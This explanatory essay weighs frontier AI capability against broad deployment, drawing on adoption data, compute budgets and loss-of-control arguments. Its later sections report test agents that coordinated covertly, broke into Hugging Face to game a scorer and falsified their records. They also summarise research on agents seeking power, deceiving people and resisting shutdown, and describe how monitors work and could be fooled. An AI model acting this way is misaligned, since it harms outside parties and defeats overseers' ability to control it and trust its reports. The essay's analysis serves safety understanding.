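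He expects AI's full effects to take decades. He advises governments to promote diffusion by investing in things that become more valuable as automation increases, including training, open data, energy and public knowledge of AI. He also favours resilience over nonproliferation, which tries to reduce risk by limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability. Neither recommendation requires AI to stop improving, but they imply that a society with good models and poor institutions should spend any additional money on its institutions.

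### How far AI has spread

About 18% of American firms were using AI in November 2025, and about 22% were by July 2026. Both figures come from the same Census Bureau survey question, reported in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half of firms would be using AI by early 2031, although adoption rarely grows at a steady rate. A count of firms also gives equal weight to a shop where one person uses a chatbot and a bank that has rebuilt a department around AI.

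Using AI does not always increase profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Some of those firms may have seen much larger effects than before, which this share does not measure. Still, the figures fit the claim that companies adopt a technology well before they learn to profit from it.

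Individuals can adopt AI faster than organisations, but they may use it only occasionally. Narayanan cites an early estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. He puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125% to 0.875%.

AI use also differs widely between countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the generally richer Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with about 14% in the Global South. The share was about 64% in the United Arab Emirates but only 28% in the United States, where many leading AI companies are based. A country can therefore build the best models without using AI the most.

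### Writing code and releasing software

Software is a good place to look for benefits because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, rather than one from the same year, because many developers that year were using AI privately.

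The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. Together they raised the number of commits, or recorded sets of changes, by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. A value of zero would mean that additional code is useless without additional human work, while a high value would mean that either could easily replace the other. At 0.25, even unlimited code would produce only a limited gain.

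Consumers gained even less. The study found more new apps overall across four app marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The additional apps may be low quality, or people may need longer to discover them. The study covers only public code and public apps, so it excludes most of the software that companies write for themselves.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of one such company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He would judge progress by pull requests, the batches of changes that programmers submit for review. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

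Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold rise. Much of that rise could have had causes other than AI, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI tools, and used coworkers to estimate what would have happened anyway. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold rise in output due to AI. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, and most of the remaining gain came as the developer used it more.

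The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods underweight gains that grow over time. But the company was unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on its use, so they advise treating the results as an upper bound for the industry.

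The typical pull request grew larger, so programmers were not simply dividing the same work into smaller pieces. But each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that programmers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues did not measure what the additional code was worth, which matters most for a claim about benefit.

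### When better models help more than more users

A simple formula shows what a developer gains from each goal:

*benefit = users × uses per user × success rate × value per success*

In an example with invented numbers, a million people each use an AI system 100 times a year, and each success is worth $2. The developer can either improve the model or double the number of users.

| | Success rate | Yearly benefit |
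|---|---|---|
| **Routine task** | 90% | $180 million |
| Better model | 99% | $198 million |
| Twice as many users | 90% | $360 million |
| **Hard task** | 10% | $20 million |
| Better model | 60% | $120 million |
| Twice as many users | 10% | $40 million |

A perfect model would add only 11% to the benefit on the routine task, so reaching more users would add much more, but on the hard task the better model multiplies the benefit by six. If 22% of firms use AI, universal adoption would multiply the number of firms using it by about 4.5. A better model could match that through its success rate alone only if the current model failed at least 78% of the time.

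Supporters of the capability goal are often thinking of the last term, value per success. A single discovery worth $1 billion would exceed five years of benefit from the routine task, even if only one laboratory used the system. If a weaker model could never make the discovery, giving it more users would not help. Under the formula, broad use is therefore the better aim for tasks that AI already does well, and capability is the better aim for valuable tasks that it can't yet do.

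A developer that measures total benefit by willingness to pay will tend to build for the rich, because a rich person may pay more to save an hour than a poor person can pay for medical advice. Someone who gives more weight to benefits for poor people has a stronger reason to seek more users, even if success rates are the same.

### Could greater capability remove the barriers?

The formula treats its four terms as separate, but a better model may also attract more users, because mistakes are expensive and people avoid unreliable tools. Suppose that each failure in the routine task costs $10 to find and repair. At a success rate of 80%, the average use loses 40 cents, and a sensible person stops using the system. At 90% it gains 80 cents, and at 99% it gains $1.88. Improving the model from 90% to 99% now more than doubles the net benefit, so it adds more than doubling the number of users would.

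More general systems can also be easier to use. Google DeepMind's general model, for example, didn't need experts to translate the Olympiad problems for it. An AI worker that could read a company's documents, learn its procedures and ask colleagues questions might require the company to reorganise much less than earlier software did. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that superintelligent AI would bring changes too great for the comparison with normal technologies to hold.

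Some evidence from software supports this reply. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete raised releases by 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%. They think future models might write code that needs less review, or take over more of the later stages. But commits grew far more than releases with each generation, so people were still a bottleneck.

Three stronger Claude models came out while He and colleagues were collecting data at a company, but their study cannot show whether better models or more practice produced the gains. Developers were gaining experience and using the tools more heavily in the same months. When the researchers entered a false release date in August 2025, their analysis produced an effect as large as those of the real releases. The gains were concentrated in newer code, where they were about 44%, while the 12% gain in code from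 before 2022 was not statistically significant.

Developers can also reduce the cost of a model's mistakes without making the model more capable. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an automated system has to be nearly flawless, whereas a tool for an expert can be useful despite its errors, because the expert can correct them. If an expert could catch each failure in the example for 50 cents instead of $10, the model with an 80% success rate would produce a net gain of $1.50 per use. A developer might lower the cost of catching failures with clearer explanations, links to evidence and an easy way to undo a change.

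Other barriers depend on trust and law. A hospital may need years of results before it lets an AI system make decisions alone, and a more capable model may need new tests because it can fail in new ways. If greater capability removed the need for human review, AI would spread faster, but the reviewers would lose the bargaining power that Brynjolfsson wants to protect.

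## How the two goals compete for computing power and feed each other

A chip being used for research can't also do *inference*, which means running a trained model, for instance to answer users' questions. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that in April 2026 AI companies were not buying enough computing power to meet demand, although the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on capacity that year. During such a shortage, a developer that gives more chips to research has to limit use, slow its service or raise its prices.

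### How developers divide their chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and training in 2024 and about $1.8 billion on inference. The figures come from press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors. They include projections for the last quarter of the year and probably exclude the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

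By 2025 inference had a larger share, but estimates of it differ. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts it at roughly half. OpenAI's audited accounts suggest that research still took more. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports that the company paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion for "cost of revenue", the expense of providing its products. Research made up 64% of these payments. Zitron believes, but doesn't know, that the research payments were for training models, and Microsoft was not OpenAI's only supplier.

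Anthropic's figures are more recent. In October 2026 the company published its prospectus, the document that a company must file before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used it to estimate how Anthropic divided its spending on computing power:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
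| Training, research and internal use | at least $1.20 billion | at least $5.93 billion |
| Paying customers | at most $1.02 billion | at most $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude | at most $119 million | at most $640 million |

Spending on serving paying customers more than doubled, but its share of the total fell from 44% to 27% because spending on research and training grew about fivefold. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its computing power.

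Most research spending on computing power goes to experiments rather than to a model's *final training run*, which produces the version the company releases. Before that run, developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on computing power in 2024. Their estimates for Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies, are 12.3% and 22.6%. Users are therefore competing mainly with experiments for computing power, and a developer could serve more of them without cancelling its next big training run.

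AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that if a leading AI company automates its own research, the share of its computing power used for outside customers would fall to about 20%. But the company's total computing power would grow so fast that it would still use more than 20 times as much for those customers as in 2024.

### Moving a tenth of the budget

Suppose Anthropic had moved a tenth of its computing budget for the first half of 2026, or $895 million, from research to serving users. The calculations in the table assume the estimates above are exact.

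| | Actual | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | $5.04 billion | −15% |
| Paying customers, if they receive all of it | $2.38 billion | $3.28 billion | +38% |
| Free users, if they receive all of it | $0.64 billion | $1.54 billion | +140% |

The same sum makes a much larger difference to users than to researchers because users start with less. Giving it to free users would more than double what they receive.

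The effect on research is easier to judge as a delay. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. If research computing grows at that rate, a 15% cut sets it back by about six weeks. That is a short wait for a cure, but it may matter a great deal to a company whose rivals are close behind. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg thinks technology leads can be only weeks long, and that he warns against any policy that delays American releases by even a month.

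Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers, so the extra capacity might have brought in as much as $6 billion. The figure would probably be lower, because waiting customers may be willing to pay less than existing ones. Even so, keeping the chips in research suggests that Anthropic expects a great deal from its next models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan that relies on recursive self-improvement, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

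### Meta's commitment

In September 2026 Zuckerberg presented the "significant majority" he had proposed in August as a safety measure. He wrote that Meta was committing that share of its computing power to serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement", according to Asianet Newsable. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, called that race one of the riskiest routes to *loss of control*, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had already made the commitment and that other laboratories could do the same, according to Business Standard.

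Nobody outside Meta can verify a claim about how much of its computing power serves people without knowing which chips count. Meta uses many of its chips for recommender systems, the software that chooses posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), outside estimates put the split between recommender systems and frontier AI at roughly half and half in mid-2025, though Meta has probably moved towards frontier AI since then. If the split were still equal and Meta spent 80% of its frontier half on research and training, recommender systems would use 50% of all its chips and AI products another 10%. Meta could then claim that 60% of its computing power served people, even though its AI laboratory used only a fifth of its own share to serve them.

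"Serving people" also needs a definition. An AI agent that books a holiday and one that designs an experiment for Meta's researchers may run the same model on the same kind of chip. Both are inference, but only the first serves a user. Generating training data for other models is also inference. A data centre's total electricity use doesn't show how much goes to each of these activities. It is also unclear how Zuckerberg would classify the ordinary training of a new model, which is neither serving people nor necessarily recursive self-improvement.

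To check the commitment, an auditor would need a full year of records showing which jobs ran on which chips and for how long, including the chips Meta rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A shorter period could mislead, since a laboratory might train heavily for three months and serve users for the other nine. Meta would also have to say whether it is counting money, chip-hours or calculations. The choice affects the result because, as Denain and Wu point out, experiments often leave chips idle and so perform fewer calculations per dollar than final training runs. Zuckerberg already supports independent evaluators for AI safety, and Meta could have them do this audit too. Without such access, even the total computing power is uncertain. Epoch estimates that Meta's AI laboratory had the equivalent of between 606,000 and 1,638,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for comparing AI hardware,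 at the end of 2025.

Even if Meta verifiably used most of its computing power outside research, that would not limit what it could build. Epoch's central estimate of Meta's computing power is 996,000 H100 equivalents. If Meta kept 40% of that for research, it would have about 398,000, slightly more than OpenAI had for all purposes at the end of 2024. A cap on the total computing power used for research would restrain the pursuit of capability more, but Zuckerberg has not offered one.

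### What users contribute to the next model

Developers earn revenue from some of the computing power they use to serve users. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, almost twice its entire computing bill. It kept about 85 cents of each dollar after paying to serve its customers, and 66 cents after also paying for partner fees and marketing. In the second quarter it made its first operating profit, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

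OpenAI's customers paid for much less than the full cost of its research. Epoch AI estimates that from August to December 2025 the company earned about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on inference. Over the whole year, its revenue was $13.07 billion, while research and development cost $19.18 billion. Investors made up the difference in the hope of future profits.

A developer can also pay for frontier research by selling to a fairly small number of companies. OpenAI serves around one billion users, but Anthropic earns much of its revenue from businesses. Nearly 12,000 organisations each spend at least $100,000 a year with it, and its five largest customers account for about a quarter of its revenue. Serving millions of poor people for free, by contrast, costs money and brings in none directly. Profitable use helps the capability goal, but the broad-use goal also includes people who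 are not profitable to serve.

Large chip purchases make developers depend on sales. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, more than twice the company's annual revenue at its mid-2026 pace. Amodei has said that a company that bought for tenfold annual growth would go bankrupt if growth were only fivefold. A developer that buys chips to build the most capable system may therefore have to find far more customers than it originally wanted.

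Users can also provide data. Their corrections and failed requests show a developer where a model performs badly, and Narayanan expects further progress to depend on this kind of learning from practice. But developers can learn from this data only if they can see it. Zuckerberg wants personal agents to have a fully private mode in which even Meta cannot see a person's information. Such a mode makes AI more acceptable to the public, but the more people use it, the less Meta can learn from serving them, which could limit how much wide use helps improve the next model.

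### How the frontier becomes cheap

Pursuing maximal capability also helps make AI widely accessible, because other developers can copy a frontier model's abilities for much less than it cost to discover them. One method is *distillation*, in which a developer collects a large model's answers to many questions and trains a smaller model to give similar ones. The small model costs less to run, and its developer can skip some of the experiments that produced the large one.

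A company can distil its own models to serve users more cheaply, but competitors can also distil those models without permission. Anthropic has accused two Chinese companies, MiniMax and DeepSeek, of doing this, and says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. The Trump administration has promised to act against Chinese companies that use distillation to copy American models. Zuckerberg defends the method by arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe", according to Fortune (2026). His company, Meta, has an interest in distillation because it is trying to catch up with the leading laboratories.

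If followers can skip experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research budgets on final training runs. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, which fits this prediction. But Z.ai's 12.3% hardly does, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax also spent far less overall on computing power for research and development, $141 million in about a year compared with OpenAI's $5 billion.

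Better algorithms and cheaper hardware also reduce the cost of reaching a given capability. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of this. More developers can afford to train a model of a given capability (the *access effect*), and each developer can train a more capable model with the same resources (the *performance effect*).

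If one company has $1 billion for a training run and another has $100 million, only the richer one can build a model that costs $1 billion to train. If efficiency then improves tenfold, the poorer company can build that model for $100 million, while the richer one can spend its $1 billion on a model that would previously have cost $10 billion. The poorer company has caught up with the old frontier but can still afford only a tenth as much computing power as the richer one.

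Pilz and his co-authors conclude that the biggest investors will tend to discover new capabilities first, even while older ones spread. How much this lead matters depends on the task. A company whose model already handles its invoices correctly may gain nothing from using a better one for that work. In a contest such as trading shares, the better system can keep winning no matter how good the other becomes. Efficiency alone therefore gives many people useful AI but doesn't make them as powerful as the biggest investors.

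### Prices and the wait for open weights

Developers usually charge by the *token*, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, but users care more about what a finished task costs. Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens and needs 20,000 tokens for a task, so the task costs 20 cents. A new model costs $5 per million tokens but reasons at greater length and needs 60,000, so the same task costs 30 cents.

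This difference helps explain why studies disagree about how fast AI is becoming cheaper. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Epoch AI, 2025) compared the token prices of models that reached the same test scores. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead looked at the cost of running the whole test, and found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. After two years, a $100 job would cost 4 cents at Epoch AI's median rate, but between $1 and $4 at the rates in *The Price of Progress*.

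Both studies predate the models of 2026, and both track the price of a fixed level of performance, so someone who always wants the newest model may see no such fall in price. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because it has a lower price and is more efficient. It also says that Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical workloads. But Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so the savings had to come from better models and software or from lower profit margins.

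Besides the price, people who want to modify a model or run it privately face a delay, because they have to wait until someone releases open weights of similar quality. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind, on an index that combines many tests. People who want to run a model on their own computer wait longer, because the model has to be small. Epoch also found in 2025 that frontier capabilities were likely to become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

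These delays are averages and may not hold for every skill. A developer that distils a frontier model might match its scores on common tests but still do worse on long or unusual tasks. The delay for cyberattack skills matters more for safety than the delay for essay writing, because it determines how long defenders have to prepare.

Somebody has to build the best system before everyone can have a good one, but this is a weaker reason to pursue maximal capability when others can catch up quickly, because not every developer has to do it. A company willing to stay six months behind could copy what works and use most of its chips to serve users. If every company did this, however, there would be no new advances to copy. Fast copying also reduces what the leader can earn from each model, which may discourage it from paying for the experiments that everyone else relies on.

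### When a developer has to choose

Over several years, a developer can often pursue both goals, because paying users fund research and research produces models that more people want. Over a few months, it has less freedom because it can't immediately turn money from new customers into new chips. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeds that capacity, short-term capacity usually costs more. If experiments and customers need the same machines in the same week, the developer has to delay one of them.

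The conflict lasts longer when the users can't pay. A bank may pay enough for the use of one chip to rent several more, but serving a village school for free takes a chip away from research without funding a replacement. Meta will learn from the bids in its planned auction for extra computing power how much revenue it gives up whenever it reserves chips for research or for free users. The amount a developer reserves for people who bid nothing will be better evidence of its commitment to broad use than its total number of users.

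Growth has so far made these choices easier. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, so they could expand by taking a larger share, but they can't do this indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing power, which triples each year while theirs quadruples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. For them to keep quadrupling each year, the industry would have to more than double its annual spending, which is already approaching $1 trillion. Unless AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth, leading developers may then have to take chips from users to expand their research, or from research to reach more users.

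## Loss of control and the case for bounded systems

If leading developers move chips from serving users to research, they will probably get more capable systems, which may be harder to control. The argument that this could end in catastrophe starts from the way developers train these systems and doesn't assume that the systems will be hostile.

### Why capable agents may be hard to control

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, are mainly concerned with agents, systems that plan and act to achieve goals. Their argument for the danger goes roughly as follows:

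1. Developers can't state exactly what they want. They reward a system for a result they can measure, and the measure leaves out things they care about. Laws have loopholes for the same reason.
2. A system may learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. The two goals can produce the same behaviour in every test and diverge only afterwards.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has more money, computers or access. An agent that plans far enough ahead therefore has a reason to seek these things, even if nobody asked it to.
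4. Autonomy removes the moments at which a person might notice a problem. An agent that works alone for a week can make thousands of decisions before anyone looks.
5. Generality gives an agent more ways to pursue a bad goal. A faulty chess program can only make bad chess moves, but a general system can write software, send messages and persuade people.
6. Greater capability makes the earlier errors more serious, because a stronger system finds loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

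Experiments support parts of this argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which models deceived people, recognised that they were being tested, or resisted being shut down before finishing a task. The third step is the most disputed. It applies mainly to agents with distant or open-ended goals, because a system that only has to translate a document this afternoon gains little from acquiring power.

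In theory, an agent that seeks reward could do best by seizing control of the mechanism that delivers it and keeping others from taking it back. The 2025 paper cites a proof that this strategy is optimal wherever it is feasible. But the proof applies to an agent that maximises reward, and training may produce an agent that is much less single-minded.

Bengio and his co-authors admit that the probability of a catastrophe is very hard to estimate, so they rely on the precautionary principle, which recommends caution when a possible harm is extreme and its likelihood unknown. Someone who gives more weight to the diseases that a delay would leave uncured could accept all six steps of their argument and still want to go ahead.

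People may also hand over control voluntarily. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose staff all work 100 times faster than she does. In one eight-hour day they would do 20 weeks of work. She could approve their proposals, and might be right to, but could not follow how they reached them. Her competitors would be doing the same, so she would fall behind if she slowed her staff down.

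Aguirre supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems which holds roughly that a controller needs as many possible responses as the system has ways of varying. He concludes that people could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors, though he concedes that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. The law is less of a problem if people only want to stop a system rather than direct everything it does. Stopping it takes a single response, provided that the system can't disable the off switch or persuade people not to use it.

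### When AI systems build their successors

Recursive self-improvement would leave less time to correct mistakes. Suppose researchers need six months to find and repair a serious flaw in a new model. If a new generation arrives once a year, they can finish before anyone uses the model to build the next one. If a generation arrives every month, six more will have been built by then, and each may have inherited the flaw.

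Aguirre expects that a system matching the best human experts would improve its own software, hardware and training. A developer under pressure from rivals could simply ask it to. He also distrusts the plan of using each generation of AI to keep the next one under control. He compares this to a fern befriending a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step might seem to work, but the company would not do what the fern wants.

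OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, expect AI to speed up safety research when people most need it. In the example, if AI shortened the repair from six months to two weeks, monthly generations would leave enough time to finish it. Much therefore depends on whether AI speeds up checking new systems as much as building them. Mathematicians could check the Riemann proof in a day because Lean gives a definite answer, but no comparable program exists for checking whether an agent has the right goals.

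Self-improvement could also put one system far ahead of all others. In the essay Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg imagines an AI that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. Its developer would then need only slightly more than 1% of the world's computing power to outperform everyone else combined. This assumes nobody copies the improvement in the meantime, but developers have so far copied one another quickly. Amodei, who expects extra intelligence to bring diminishing returns, would also doubt the gains could continue for long.

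### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. Some of these were unintentionally impossible.

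OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. On 8 July some of them began leaving messages for one another on a shared server that supplied software. The research organisation METR investigated what followed, with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the experiments used this message board. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

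The agents used previously unknown software flaws and passwords they had found online. They ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI's security staff did not trace it to their own test until 20 July.

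METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, although Fortune (2026) had reported that they seemed to be looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

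The agents divided up the work, and one issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Others refused to take part, and a few disrupted the transfer of private data. One agent paused after writing that it should not do unauthorised harm, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

These events fit several steps of the loss-of-control argument. The agents pursued a score by means that OpenAI had not intended, and they collected passwords and access that would be useful for many purposes. Their generality also mattered, because the same agents could find software flaws, read a research paper about their own test and organise hundreds of others.

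The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to preserve themselves or escape human control. The agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI could still shut the test down once its staff understood what was happening. A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. A more capable model might recognise an impossible task and stop, or it might carry out a similar attack without leaving messages that investigators could read. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says today's models already make loss of control possible.

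METR's findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says that, except where noted, the company removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour.

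### Control as ordinary engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, whose dangers come more from poor management than from AI becoming a rival to humans. They expect people to control it by methods that other industries already use. Engineers can give a program only the access it needs, install automatic cut-offs and keep records, while regulators and courts punish companies that fail to take these precautions.

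Much of what happened in July supports them. The agents in the test lacked the protections that OpenAI includes in its customers' versions. When OpenAI later added its standard instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The company also says that its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

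There were also organisational failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs or failed to act on them. In late May, one team had seen an agent using a message board and the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not know how significant this was. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

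However, OpenAI improved its monitors after studying the incident, so the monitors' success in detecting it is weak evidence that they would detect a different one. Agents that learn to falsify their records may also learn to write misleading reasoning. Even after a hundredfold reduction, a developer that ran 100 times as many agents could expect about as many attacks as before.

Aguirre sees a deeper difference between AI and ordinary engineering. People who build a better aircraft have to understand aircraft better, but developers can train a stronger AI system without understanding how it works. If he is right, the methods of other industries will protect people only if developers deliberately keep their safeguards ahead of their models. OpenAI has promised to do so, even if it has to slow down.

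### Many services in place of one agent

People who doubt that safeguards will keep up want developers to build bounded systems instead. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each do a particular task. One might design a bridge, another estimate its cost and a third check the design for faults. Each would have a defined job and a limited budget, and would stop when the job was done.

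Some services would develop new ones, which people would commission when no existing service could do what they needed. The collection could therefore become as general as AGI, and could even automate AI research, without any one system having long-term goals of its own. Drexler's design allows a service to act as an agent within its task. A service could also be highly capable without being general, since designing bridges at a superhuman level, for example, requires no knowledge of politics.

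Users would lose the convenience of one assistant that understands a whole project and handles it from start to finish. Someone would have to divide the work, and each transfer between services would take time and might lose information. Aguirre cites Drexler's model as an example of AI whose parts people can understand, but concedes that such systems may take more engineering effort than a single large network.

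Giving AI systems separate tasks also doesn't guarantee that they will act separately. OpenAI gave its agents individual tasks and tried to isolate them, yet hundreds of them formed what some called a "swarm". They were all general models, with far more skills than their tasks required. Drexler's services would be safer if they were too specialised to organise a swarm, but a service that writes software or manages other services might be able to.

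### Leaving out one of three properties

Aguirre's rule against combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence would permit a self-driving car. It would also permit a highly intelligent general adviser, as long as people took the actions.

The first is a limit on computing power. Governments would cap the calculations that go into any model's output at 10²⁷, more than any system had used when he wrote, and cap the model's running speed at 10²⁰ calculations a second. AI chips could help to enforce the caps if they were built, for instance, to connect only to approved chips or to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licence. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so governments would not need to watch every programmer.

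The second is legal liability. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if the developer had not been careless, and executives could be personally liable. A developer could escape this strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, or that people could reliably control it. Regulators would also license systems, with stricter requirements for more capable ones. At the highest level, developers would have to give numerical safety guarantees before building a system.

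Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little under the cap. Training AlphaFold took about one hundred-thousandth as much computing power as training GPT-4, a general model from 2023, so many valuable scientific tools would fall far below the cap. A developer could also use half its permitted computing power for general training and half for one specialty. But he accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

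He argues that waiting is still the better choice because people can build AGI later but may not be able to reverse a disaster. He writes that almost everyone would still receive the benefits. This argument is least convincing for people who are already ill, since some of them would die during the delay. Their loss has to be weighed against the risk to everyone else, and how much weight to give it is a question of values.

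### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to separate intelligence from the pursuit of goals. His proposed *Scientist AI* would estimate how likely a statement is to be true and explain why, but it would have no goals for what people did with the answer. The 2025 paper describes a model of the world that produces theories and a second component that uses them to answer questions. The 2026 paper focuses on the Predictor, which makes the predictions.

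Developers would first sort the training data. They would label most text as a claim that someone made, with the source and date, and label direct measurements and proven statements as facts. An ordinary language model learns to continue a conspiracy theorist's post in the same style. The Predictor would instead treat the post as evidence about its writer and estimate separately whether the theory was true.

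They would then train the Predictor to approximate a *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a statement is true given some prior assumptions and all the evidence. Training would never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer, so rewards would give it no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Current chatbots, by contrast, learn partly from people's approval, which can teach them to flatter users, and many agents learn from whether they completed a task.

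A separate program would decide whether to release each answer or allow an action. It would use the Predictor to estimate how much the answer or action would raise the odds of a specified harm. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.1% if the system does nothing and 0.3% if it acts. Acting roughly triples the odds, so a program that allowed at most a doubling would block it. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent could install a software update only if the predicted risks were below limits people had set in advance.

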